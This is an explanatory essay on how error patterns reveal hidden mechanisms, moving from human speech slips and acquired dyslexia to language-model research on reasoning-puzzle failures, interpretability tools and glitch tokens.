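# Inferring hidden mechanisms in language models from the structure of their errors

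## How slips and brain damage revealed the parts of human language

Error analysis means working out how a system functions from its failures. Linguists have applied it to speech since the 1890s, when the philologist Rudolf Meringer began recording the slips of the tongue he heard in Vienna. Neurologists have applied it even longer to patients who lost part of their language to a stroke or a wound. Researchers now try the same reasoning on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learned their procedure for writing fluent text during training, and no engineer specified it, so researchers can't look it up. A wrong sum might show how a model represents numbers, and a wrong answer to a trick question might show which cue it relied on.

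Errors can reveal how people produce sentences in ways that correct speech doesn't. Someone who says "this seat has a spring in it" may have recalled the whole sentence from memory, strung it together word by word, or laid out the grammar first and added the sounds later. The listener hears the same sentence in every case, but each procedure has its own weak points and so produces different mistakes when it breaks down.

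### Slips of the tongue

In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, Fromkin (1971) drew on more than 600 slips that she and her colleagues had heard over three years, and first used them to identify the parts of speech production. She reasoned that whatever moves as a unit in a slip must be a unit in the process that plans speech. One speaker said "frish gotto" for "fish grotto", moving the "r" without the "g", so "gr" cannot be a single unit. The "ch" in "chilly" does move as a unit, even though it is phonetically a "t" run into a "sh". One speaker moved all of it in saying "chitty pilly" for "pretty chilly", and Fromkin found no English slip that split a "ch". Some slips move only part of a sound. In "glear plue sky", for "clear blue sky", the first consonants of "clear" and "blue" exchanged only their voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that distinguishes "g" from "k"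 and "b" from "p".

Garrett (1975), in *The Analysis of Sentence Production*, turned from the parts to the order in which speakers assemble them. He and a colleague had collected about 3,400 slips, and he focused mainly on exchanges, in which two elements of a sentence trade places. An exchange shows that the speaker was planning both elements at once, even though one was meant to come some distance after the other.

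In the slip "this spring has a seat in it", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits to Garrett's later work, two nouns have changed places. The sentence is still grammatical, but it no longer makes sense. When two whole words in the same clause changed places in Garrett's collection, they belonged to the same grammatical class 84% of the time, noun with noun or verb with verb. In all 17 swaps between clauses, the two words also belonged to the same class.

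Unlike word exchanges, exchanges of single sounds usually involve words of different classes. About four in five sound exchanges within a clause did so, as when a speaker said that Bill "snovels show", trading sounds between a verb and a noun. The exchanged sounds also tend to be closer together than exchanged words. Bock and Levelt (1994), in *Language Production*, cite Garrett's later finding that both sounds came from the same phrase in 87% of sound exchanges, compared with only 19% for the words in word exchanges.

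So word exchanges depend heavily on grammatical class and only a little on closeness, while the reverse is true of sound exchanges. A single process that placed words and sounds together would not explain this difference. Garrett proposed that speakers work at two levels. At the first, which he called functional, the speaker has chosen the words and given each a role in the sentence, such as subject or object, but has not yet put them in order. Two nouns with similar roles can be swapped at this level, however far apart they will be in the finished sentence. At the second, positional level, the words are in order with their sounds attached, and nearby sounds can be swapped because they are close together.

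The best evidence for the second level comes from word endings. A speaker who meant "she's already packed two trunks" said "she's already trunked two packs". The stems "pack" and "trunk" swapped places, while the endings "-ed" and "-s" stayed where they were. Slips of this kind mostly ignore grammatical class, and here a noun took a verb's place and ending. Garrett had no example of the reverse, in which two endings trade places and the stems stay put. He concluded that the speaker first builds a sentence frame containing the endings and small grammatical words, then inserts the stems, so a stem put in the wrong slot takes that slot's ending.

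The endings also change their pronunciation to suit the new stem. One of Fromkin's speakers meant to say "plant the seeds" and said "plan the seats". The "t" of "plant" replaced the "d" of "seed", and the plural ending changed from the "z" sound of "seeds" to the "s" sound of "seats". In another slip, "an aunt's money" became "a money's aunt". The article lost its "n", and the possessive ending changed from an "s" sound to a "z" sound. Garrett counted about 20 slips that called for an adjustment of this kind and found it in every one. So at the moment of the slip, the ending was only "plural" or "possessive", and it got its sound later.

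Fromkin argued that the switch between "a" and "an" is specific to the article and doesn't come from a general difficulty in pronouncing certain sequences. English speakers readily say "America is", which has the same weak vowel directly before another vowel. The switch must therefore happen after the error in the sounds and before the brain sends commands to the muscles, so Fromkin gave it its own stage in a five-stage path from meaning to utterance.

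Later accounts give the sounds a stage to themselves, where Garrett had put some of the work on sounds at the same level as the frame. Bock and Levelt take a speaker through the sentence "she was handing him some broccoli" and invent an error for each step:

- In choosing words, the speaker may pick a near neighbour in meaning and say "cauliflower".
- In assigning jobs, the speaker may reverse the two people. The result is "he was handing her some broccoli", with both pronouns in the right form, and never "him was handing she".
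- In putting the frame together, the speaker may attach an ending to the wrong word, as in "she was hand himming some broccoli".

The speaker spells out the sounds only after these steps. Dell and Reich, in *Stages in sentence production*, found that misplaced sounds tend to produce real words and that substituted words often resemble the intended word in both sound and meaning. Garrett, however, had found no preference for real words in his own collection. If Dell and Reich are right, information passes between the stages, which weakens the claim that they are independent but doesn't rule out that the stages exist.

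Slips are rare, with speakers choosing the wrong word an estimated 0.25 to 2.3 times per thousand words, so a mechanism inferred from them might apply only to failures and have little to do with ordinary speech. Bock and Levelt answer that the most persuasive hypotheses rest on what stays right when something else goes wrong. In "trunked two packs", the "-ed" and "-s" are informative because they did exactly what they do in a correct sentence. Collections of overheard slips have other weaknesses, such as listeners missing some kinds of slip more than others, but psychologists can also deliberately induce slips. In one method, a volunteer silently reads pairs such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", then has to say "barn door" aloud in a hurry, and sometimes says "darn bore".

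### Reading after brain damage

A healthy speaker's slip is over in a second, but brain damage can cause a person to make the same kind of mistake for years, which gives investigators time to run tests.

*Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia* (Marshall and Newcombe, 1966) describes a man identified as G.R. In 1944 he fell from a lorry, and a bullet from his own gun went through the left side of his brain. About twenty years later, he scored average or better on nonverbal reasoning tests and could repeat any word he heard. But he read the printed word CANARY aloud as "parrot", ANTIQUE as "vase" and GNOME as "pixie".

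Marshall and Newcombe showed him about 2,000 printed words over two weeks. Among the words with a clear grammatical class, he correctly read 45% of the nouns, 16% of the adjectives and 6% of the verbs. He read none of the 20 prepositions, although he could point to the right picture for "the cup is under the table". When he got a noun wrong, his answer was usually related to it in meaning.

"Parrot" looks and sounds nothing like "canary". To read "canary" as "parrot", G.R. must have got from the letters to part of the word's meaning, perhaps that it was a bird people keep in cages, without retrieving its sound. There must therefore be a route from print to meaning that does not pass through pronunciation. Marshall and Newcombe described reading aloud as finding a dictionary entry and then turning it into speech, and they placed the damage in the second step. When G.R. read BUSH as "tree",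 he conveyed that the word was a noun for a plant with branches but lost the detail that separates a bush from a tree.

Marshall and Newcombe also considered other explanations. People who misunderstand the task and say the first thing that comes to mind often give opposites, but G.R. never did. His remarks also suggest that he was looking for a particular word. When shown CANAL, for example, he said "not river ... small river". He could pronounce the words he misread, since he read THUNDER as "storm" and STORM as "thunder". The damage had not erased a fixed set of entries either. Marshall and Newcombe retested him on 100 words that he had misread a week earlier as words of related meaning. He read 18 correctly, repeated the same error on 37 and made a new error of the same kind on 27.

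Psychologists later named this condition deep dyslexia. LibreTexts' *Reading Disorders* adds that these patients have difficulty with non-words, invented strings such as "wint" that a normal reader can pronounce at sight. The best-known argument that infers the structure of reading from brain damage also relies heavily on non-words, but it is based on two other patients.

Bullinaria summarises both cases in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. McCarthy and Warrington reported in 1986 that KT read every regular word and non-word correctly but only 47% of irregular words, which have misleading spellings, such as "pint". Funnell reported in 1983 that WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

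The two-route account of reading explains the pair by proposing that a skilled reader can either look up a whole word in a store of known words or convert its letters into sounds by rule. "Pint" needs the look-up, because the rules would make it rhyme with "mint". "Mint" itself can be read either way, but "wint" needs the rules, because it isn't a real word and so isn't in the store. Damage to the look-up leaves a reader like KT, who depends on the rules and stumbles on words that break them. Such patients often pronounce an irregular word as if it were regular, as someone using only the rules would. A reader like WB, whose rules are damaged, can read aloud only the words in the store. On this account, a deep dyslexic has also lost the rules and reads through a damaged look-up.

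Neuropsychologists call such a pair a double dissociation, in which one damaged system fails task A but not task B, and another fails B but not A. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients. KT's errors could occur because irregular words are harder and any damage would affect them first, but WB reads most real words and fails on non-words. Researchers still dispute whether a double dissociation proves that the two abilities have separate mechanisms.

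### What makes an error count as evidence

All these arguments have the same form. An error pattern is evidence for a mechanism to the extent that the mechanism predicts it and its rivals do not, where a rival mechanism is a different internal process that would produce the same errors. In the notation of probability, with $E$ for the observed errors and $M_1$ and $M_2$ for two candidate mechanisms:

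$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid E)}{P(M_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M_1)}{P(E \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The left side is how much more probable $M_1$ is than $M_2$ after we see the errors, and the last fraction is how much more probable it was before. The errors change this ratio only through the middle fraction. If both mechanisms predict the errors equally well, that fraction is 1, and collecting more of the same errors won't help us choose between the mechanisms.

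Garrett's counts allow a rough comparison of two accounts of word exchanges. Let $M_1$ be the account that words trade places because they have similar grammatical jobs, and $M_2$ the account that they trade places only because they are close together. Sound exchanges provide a rough estimate of how often nearby words share a grammatical class by chance. When exactly one word separated the two words involved, they shared a class in 15 of 56 sound exchanges (27%) and 37 of 49 word exchanges (76%). Each same-class word exchange therefore favours $M_1$ by nearly three to one, and each mixed exchange favours $M_2$ by about as much. Multiplying these odds across the 37 same-class and 12 mixed exchanges overwhelmingly favours $M_1$. This result overstates the evidence, because the 76% comes from the same data it is used to predict, and because multiplying the odds assumes the slips are independent,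 when a large share came from Garrett himself and the colleagues he saw most.

Usually nobody can quantify the rival explanations, so the argument depends on finding a consequence that only one of them has. Garrett faced a serious rival of this sort. In 92% of his sound exchanges, both sounds came from stressed syllables. An earlier account attributed this to the motor system, where commands for stressed sounds are more strongly active and so are produced too early. Garrett's own account could also accommodate the stress pattern, so the evidence that separated the two came from word endings. If the slip in "plan the seats" had happened among commands to the muscles, the plural ending would already have been a command for "z" and would have stayed one. It came out as "s", so the slip must have happened before that stage.

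The two-route account faces a similar difficulty with KT, whose scores alone cannot show whether there are one or two routes. Bullinaria trained a single artificial neural network on regular and irregular words together, with no separate look-up. He reports that when he damaged it, the network also lost the irregular words first and made the same regularising errors. However, his single-route networks failed to reproduce WB's pattern.

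### Language models, and how to look inside one

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer has two main components, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. After "the keys to the cabinet", for example, a head may retrieve the information that the subject is plural from "keys". The feed-forward network then transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

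The contents of the layers come from training rather than being written by hand. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next, so the reasoning can help the model reach its answer, much as writing down the carried digits helps a person do long multiplication. But the reasoning is still generated text, and it can misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

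Because of sampling, a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. When it occasionally gets something wrong that it usually gets right, the error is a slip, as it is for a person. An error is systematic when it recurs in a predictable form on a definable class of inputs.

Suppose a model continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "is". It may have matched the verb's number to the nearest noun, or "cabinet is" may have been so common in its training text that the model produced it regardless of the grammar. The error fits both explanations, and researchers have three main tools for investigating further.

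A probe is a small model trained to read information from a larger model's internal states. Here it might read whether the state just before the verb encodes "singular" or "plural". If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the larger model may not use it.

Ablation means removing or blanking part of a model to see what changes. A researcher could switch off the attention heads that carry information from "cabinet" to the verb and see whether the error goes away. Psychologists did much the same to small neural networks long before chatbots existed. Bullinaria describes deleting units or connections to imitate a stroke, and adding noise to all the weights to imitate diseases such as Alzheimer's.

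An intervention changes an internal state and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The researcher could change only the part of the state at "cabinet" that marks it as singular, making it plural. The model should then write "are" if it took its verb from the nearest noun, but still write "is" if it was repeating a familiar sequence.

Garrett could not have a speaker produce the same sentence again with one element changed, and Marshall and Newcombe had no uninjured copy of G.R. to test beside him. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy it, run one prompt a thousand times, damage one copy and keep the other intact, and read every number the model computes between prompt and output. A researcher can therefore check a guess drawn from a model's errors, whereas people who studied human speech mostly had to argue from more errors. But the companies that own many of the strongest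 models let outsiders see only the text, so outsiders studying those models mostly have to argue from errors too, as Garrett did.

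## What can go wrong between an error and its explanation

Garrett drew his conclusions from slips that he and his colleagues happened to hear and write down. Psychologists have since found several ways such evidence can mislead, and each has a counterpart in research on language models.

### Which errors people notice

Cutler (1981) warned in *The reliability of speech error data* that listeners notice some kinds of slip more readily than others. A tally of overheard slips therefore reflects both how often speakers make each kind and how often listeners catch it. Most people would notice "heft lemisphere" for "left hemisphere", but "left lemisphere" is easier to miss because only one sound is wrong. Listeners also unintentionally correct what they hear, so they may write down a slip that breaks the sound rules of English as a normal-sounding word, or not record it at all.

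Alderete and Davies (2018), in *Investigating Perceptual Biases, Data Reliability, and Data Discovery*, had eight people collect slips of the tongue from audio recordings of unscripted English. The collectors found different slips in the same recordings, but patterns in the slips occurred at similar frequencies across collectors. So a collector can miss many slips and still get the proportions about right, at least when everyone works under the same conditions.

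The proportion of slips that were exchanges depended on how the slips were collected. Alderete, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Speech errors and phonological patterns*, report that exchanges made up 47 of 839 slips (5.6%) that collectors noted on the spot, but only 2 of 533 (0.4%) that they found in recordings. Someone who can replay a recording picks up many small slips that a listener in conversation would miss, so the conspicuous exchanges make up a smaller share of the total.

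Garrett relied mainly on exchanges, but he argued from their form, so their frequency matters less to his argument. A collection bias would damage his argument about grammatical class only if listeners were better at noticing, say, a noun swapped with another noun than a noun swapped with a verb. Word slips noted on the spot did keep to grammatical class more than those from recordings, but the difference was not statistically significant. His evidence from word endings is more vulnerable to mishearing. If a speaker had said "plan the seats" with the "z" sound of "seeds" still on the end, a listener could easily have heard and written down an ordinary "seats".

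In one case, better data changed the favoured mechanism. In an earlier collection, only about 1% of sound slips broke the rules of English for combining sounds. One common explanation was that speakers slot sounds into a template for each syllable, and the template has no place for an illegal combination. But Alderete and colleagues found violations in 1.6% of the sound slips noted on the spot and in about 5.5% of those from recordings. In 1993, Dell and colleagues had built a small neural network that produced words one sound at a time without a template, and about 96% of its errors followed the rules. The network could account for the human slips once the share that followed the rules had dropped from 99% to about 95%, and Alderete and colleagues concluded that the templates were not really necessary. Chance also explained some of the regularity. In substitutions at the start of a consonant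 cluster, such as "plue" for "blue", 81% of the real slips were legal, compared with 78% when the researchers shuffled the intruding sounds at random.

Fromkin accepted that she had failed to hear many slips. She compared her collection with about a hundred slips that two other linguists had found on tape, and saw no sharp discrepancies. Frisch and Wright (2002) gave a stronger defence in *The phonetics of phonological speech errors*, where they measured sound waves instead of relying on their ears. They had nine people recite tongue twisters such as "sit zap zoo sip", and measured the voicing, length and loudness of each "s" and "z". They found many partial errors, somewhere between the two sounds, and careful listeners could miss some of them. But complete switches from one sound to the other were more common than they would be if they were only extreme partial errors. So the units that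 Fromkin inferred from her notebook do seem to exist, although the notebook left out partial errors.

Language model failures posted online are a biased sample of errors, as are slips of the tongue that a listener happens to notice. People share wrong answers that are funny or alarming, as when Google's search assistant recommended putting glue on pizza in 2024, but they rarely share a date that is off by a year. Such posts show that an error can happen, but not how often, or what else the model gets wrong on similar questions. To reduce this bias, researchers can choose the questions in advance and keep every answer, much as they can record speech instead of relying on the slips they overhear.

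Researchers still have to classify the errors. When there are thousands, many researchers have another language model label them, and that model has its own biases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to mathematics questions. It misjudged 14 of 20 cases, including questions it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers misled it. When it first solved each question itself and was given that solution as a reference, it misjudged only 3. Speech researchers deal with the same problem by having a second person check every slip, and Alderete and colleagues threw out at least a quarter of the slips their collectors submitted.

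### Errors that the speaker catches first

Even a perfect recording contains only the slips that a speaker said aloud. Psychologists have argued for fifty years about whether this explains one of the best-known patterns in slips, the tendency of misplaced sounds to form real words. Baars, Motley and MacKay demonstrated this lexical bias in 1975 with the word-pair method, in which people turned "barn door" into "darn bore" more readily than they turned "bad game" into "gad bame".

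The everyday slips that Dell and Reich studied show the same bias toward real words. They also include more mixed errors than expected, in which the wrong word resembles the right one in both meaning and sound. Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990) give "lobster" and "oyster" as an example. Garrett's separate levels do not easily explain either pattern. If speakers choose their words first and add the sounds later, there is no reason for sound errors to form real words so often, or for wrongly chosen words to sound so often like the right ones.

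Dell and Reich attributed these patterns to feedback. When a speaker is about to say "cat", the word activates its sounds, and the sounds send some activation back to every word that contains them. "Calf" gets activation from two sources because it shares meaning and sounds with "cat", while "dog" shares only meaning. So the speaker is more likely to say "calf" by mistake than "dog". Feedback also makes "darn bore" a more likely slip than "gad bame", because misplaced sounds that form a word get activation from that word, and "gad bame" has no words to supply it.

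Baars and colleagues proposed that speakers check their planned speech before saying it. This monitor might check whether each planned item is a word, in which case it would stop nonwords like "gad bame" more often than real words like "darn bore". It could also explain mixed errors, because a wrong word that resembles the right one in two ways is easier to miss. Both accounts therefore predict both patterns, so collecting more slips of the same kind can't distinguish the accounts.

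Speakers certainly have a monitor of some kind. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) describes experiments in which some slips would have produced a taboo phrase. People made fewer of these slips than neutral ones, but their skin response, a measure of sweating, rose on the taboo trials even when they said nothing wrong. They had apparently made the slip internally and stopped it. This doesn't show that the monitor also causes the lexical bias, and researchers have looked for cases where the two accounts predict different results.

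One such prediction is that the other items on the list shouldn't matter if the bias comes from feedback, which is automatic, but could matter if it comes from a monitor, which could become less strict. Baars and colleagues reported that people held back nonword slips when the list included some real words, but not when it contained only nonwords. This seemed to be good evidence for a monitor, but when Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen repeated the experiment with tighter controls in 2005, nonword lists reduced the number of *word* slips. They argued that feedback creates the bias and that the monitor then adapts to the list, rejecting words when the list contains only nonwords.

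The same three researchers, Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen, had also suggested that such errors may be misreadings. In a conference abstract, *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, they described asking people to read nonwords such as "pood gath" aloud quickly. More people said "good path" when the list included real words. But someone who expects words may misread "pood gath" before any speech planning begins. If so, the experiment measured reading errors and has little to do with feedback or monitoring.

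Timing gives another way to test the monitor. In *More on Lexical Bias*, Nozari and Dell (2009) told people to check their planned speech and hold back anything that wasn't a word. The check took about 300 milliseconds. People speak at around five syllables a second, so each check would take as long as saying a syllable and a half, and Nozari and Dell concluded that speakers do it rarely in daily life, if at all. The weak point in this argument is that a deliberate check may be slower than a habitual one.

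Nooteboom and Quené (2008), in *Self-monitoring and feedback*, looked at slips that the speaker cuts short, such as "d... barn door". They added up the results of eight published experiments:

| | Would form words | Would form nonwords |
|---|---|---|
| Completed exchanges | 234 | 132 |
| Interrupted exchanges | 172 | 177 |

If feedback alone causes the bias, and the monitor catches word and nonword slips equally often, the interrupted slips should favour words just as the completed ones do. If the monitor alone causes it, by catching more nonwords, the interrupted slips should favour nonwords. The even split fits a mixture, with feedback producing more word slips and the monitor catching more nonword ones. This support is weak, since the share of words among the interrupted slips ranged from 42% to 83% between experiments, but Nooteboom and Quené's own two experiments also pointed to a mixture.

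Even that leaves open where the feedback happens. Roelofs (2004), in *Comprehension-Based Versus Production-Internal Feedback in Planning Spoken Words*, describes WEAVER++, a computer model in which activation runs only forwards from words to sounds. The planned sounds then activate a separate network for understanding speech. The model still produces both the lexical bias and the mixed errors, which Rapp and Goldrick had claimed specifically support backward links inside the speech-producing network. In their reply, they agreed that there was no clear evidence either way.

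Many language-model systems revise or filter their answers before showing them. A model that writes out its reasoning can try an answer, reject it and try another. The company running it may filter some outputs, or generate several answers and show only the best-scoring one. Suppose that the wrong programs a coding assistant produces nearly always run without crashing. The model may know the programming language well and make mistakes only in the logic. Or it may write many programs that crash, and the assistant may run each program and discard the ones that do. The user sees the same errors either way. Anyone with access to the discarded drafts can tell which explanation is right by counting the crashes. Outsiders usually don't have those drafts, and several companies show users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

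### Failing a test without lacking the ability

When a test requires more than one skill, an error may come from a skill other than the one being studied. In *A Novel Approach for Studying Speech Errors*, Schütze, Kim and Anderson showed 48 people a sentence one word at a time, gave them a quick number task and then had them say the sentence aloud. About a quarter of the responses contained a slip, but many other mistakes came from other parts of the task. After reading that a fugitive had assaulted a bus driver, followed by the number word "SIX", people often said that six fugitives had done it. Others said "Dan" for "Dana", probably because they had misread the name. The researchers excluded both kinds of mistake because neither is good evidence about how people build sentences.

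Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements auxiliary task demands. A young child may understand what another person believes and still fail a test of it because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the same happens with language models. To find out whether a model prefers the grammatical one of two sentences, a researcher can ask it which is better or compare the probabilities it gives them. Asking adds a demand, because the model has to understand the question and report a judgement. Hu and Frank tested analogy and reasoning both by having the model write an answer and by comparing the probabilities it gave to answers they supplied.

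Scores were lower on the more demanding version in all four areas tested, and the gap was largest for models that were smaller or had less training. So when a small model fails a test that a large one passes, it may have the same knowledge but be worse at taking the test. An easier format can instead overstate what a model knows, because the model may pick the right option from a clue in the wording.

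A much more public dispute about task demands began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave puzzles to models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so adding disks makes the puzzle much longer without changing the rules. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom.

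On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The Apple researchers concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise to harder problems.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. He pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds only three people, so the Apple researchers had marked models as failing for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions don't fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, which take over 160,000 tokens even at five tokens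 a move. Some models had written that they were leaving out the remaining moves to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models succeeded.

Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. His program test is also weakened by the fact that the program is a standard textbook exercise, which a model could write from memory. But he was right about the unsolvable puzzles, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) confirmed a few weeks later. With only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, though any number of pairs can cross in a boat for four by repeating one short routine. The Apple researchers' Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time so that the models wouldn't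 run out of space, and the models still got into trouble at around eight disks, where the solution has only 255 moves.

There is another rival explanation, in which the model knows exactly what to do and occasionally slips. If it gets each move right with probability $p$, and its slips are independent, its chance of completing the whole puzzle is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly with probability $p = 0.999$, its chance of completing the shortest solution without a wrong move is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. So accuracy can collapse when a few disks are added, even if the model is equally reliable at every move. If this explains the collapse, the first wrong move should come at a different place on each attempt, and checking every move should prevent the collapse.

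In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) checked every move. They split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and gave several fresh runs of a model the current position and the strategy for each one. The runs voted on each move, and the system finished without a mistake. Models can therefore carry out the individual steps of a very long solution if something else keeps track of the position. The experiment did not test whether they could find the strategy or keep track of the position themselves.

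Slips can't explain all of Apple's results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. If the slip rate were constant, the model would fail more often on the longer solution. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training, an explanation that has little to do with length. So the widely reported fall to zero had at least three causes on different puzzles, even though the accuracy curves looked much alike.

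### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

In the Hanoi dispute, each explanation made some prediction that the others did not, so a better experiment could help. Anderson (1978) argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural experiments sometimes cannot distinguish between explanations. Psychologists were then debating whether people imagine objects using something like a picture or something like a list of statements. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object at different angles, they take longer when the difference in angle is larger. This would happen if they were turning a mental picture, but also if they stored the angle as a number and updated it in small steps.

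Anderson showed how to construct such a rival in general. Suppose a theory has three parts: $E$ turns what a person sees into an internal representation, $T$ transforms the representation, and $D$ turns the result into a response. Let $f$ translate each of these representations into one of another kind without losing anything, so that $f^{-1}$ can translate it back. The rival theory uses

$$E' = f \circ E, \qquad T' = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D' = D \circ f^{-1}$$

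where $\circ$ means "applied after". When we put the three parts together, every $f$ meets an $f^{-1}$ and they cancel:

$$D' \circ T' \circ E' = D \circ T \circ E$$

The rival mechanism produces the same response to every input, including the same wrong responses, so even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one mechanism. This is a problem of identifiability.

Critics, including the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, replied that the rival theory is contrived. Its $T'$ translates back into the original representation, does what the first theory does, and translates again, so it needs extra machinery and ought to take more time. Anderson, whose argument applied only to behaviour, allowed that simplicity could favour one theory and that evidence from the brain might decide between them.

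Ordinary training can also produce rivals of this sort unintentionally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of small neural networks that draw the same picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the site varied the networks behind them. The researchers used gradient descent to train the other network to reproduce the finished image. This is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

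The Picbreeder network and the trained network drew almost exactly the same skull. But when Kumar and colleagues changed single weights in the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened or one eye closed, and the rest of the skull stayed intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing, such as the skull's symmetry, separately in several places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

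These tiny networks each draw one picture. Because an image has a limited number of points, someone could test the networks on every input they will ever get and find no useful difference. Only changing the weights revealed one. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models have the same kind of internal disorder. For interpreting errors, the example is enough to show that a model can behave as if it had a neat mechanism without having one.

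### Questions to put to an error study

Anyone who reads a study that infers a mechanism from a model's errors can ask:

- **How did the researchers sample the errors?** A list of striking failures can only show that an error is possible. To learn how common it is, they need every answer to a fixed set of questions, and labels that someone has checked.
- **Do the errors repeat?** A model that gives the same wrong answer a hundred times out of a hundred probably needs a different explanation from one that gives it twice. Researchers can find out cheaply by running the same prompt again.
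- **Which rival mechanism predicts the same errors?** The rivals include editing before output and demands of the test itself. Even a double dissociation can have one, since damage to a single network sometimes produces it.
- **Did the prediction come first?** Any large collection of errors contains some patterns by chance, and it is easy to think of a mechanism for a pattern one has already seen. Nooteboom and Quené worked out what feedback, monitoring and a mixture would each predict before they compared the accounts with their new data.
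- **Did an intervention confirm it?** If the proposed mechanism really produces the errors, changing it inside the model should change them in the way the researchers predicted.

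## Single strange errors traced to a cause

Marshall and Newcombe learned a lot about reading from one man who read CANARY as "parrot". Researchers have also studied single odd errors in language models, often after someone posted one online. Such errors are a poor guide to how often models fail, but even one can lead researchers to a mechanism, especially if the explanation predicts failures nobody has seen yet.

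### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, kept finding the same odd strings while sorting the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models into groups of related tokens. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model sometimes replied "You are a banana" when asked to repeat "guiActiveUn", and it answered some of the strings with insults.

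They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and used ChatGPT to recheck the few thousand it seemed to get wrong. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were word fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". The other 133 or so made the models stall, invent an answer or respond bizarrely.

Developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, and often use different text for each. The usual method starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so a common enough string becomes a single token. SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary came from raw web pages, including Reddit threads, online shops and game logs, and that the developers left much of this material out of the training text. They called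 this a "possible, partial explanation".

Rarity in the training text would explain the failures because training shapes a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, mostly when the token appears in that text. The embedding of a token that almost never appears stays near its starting values or shrinks towards zero, so it carries little information about which string the user typed.

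If this is right, researchers should be able to find glitch tokens from the embeddings alone, before seeing any errors. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, did so. Many models have separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens, and for these they looked for unusually short reading embeddings, with numbers close to zero. Other models use one set for both, so Land and Bartolo looked at direction instead. Training constantly pushes down the probability of tokens that are never the right answer, which moves their embeddings in a similar direction. If $u$ is the average embedding of some tokens known to be unused, the distance of a token $t$ with embedding $e_t$ is

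$$d(t) = 1 - \frac{e_t \cdot u}{\lVert e_t \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A distance near zero means that the token's embedding points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it even a 1% chance of coming next. Because OLMo's training text is public, they could also check the explanation directly, and they found that the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in that text. They confirmed 175 of OLMo's 993 most suspicious tokens but only 16 of the other 48,582, so a token on the suspect list was over 500 times as likely to be confirmed as one that wasn't.

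Whether a model can repeat a string seems to depend at least partly on its training text. GPT-J and Phi-2 use the same vocabulary as GPT-2 but were trained on different text, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed Land and Bartolo's test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from its training text, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 glitch tokens there, compared with 200 in GPT-J.

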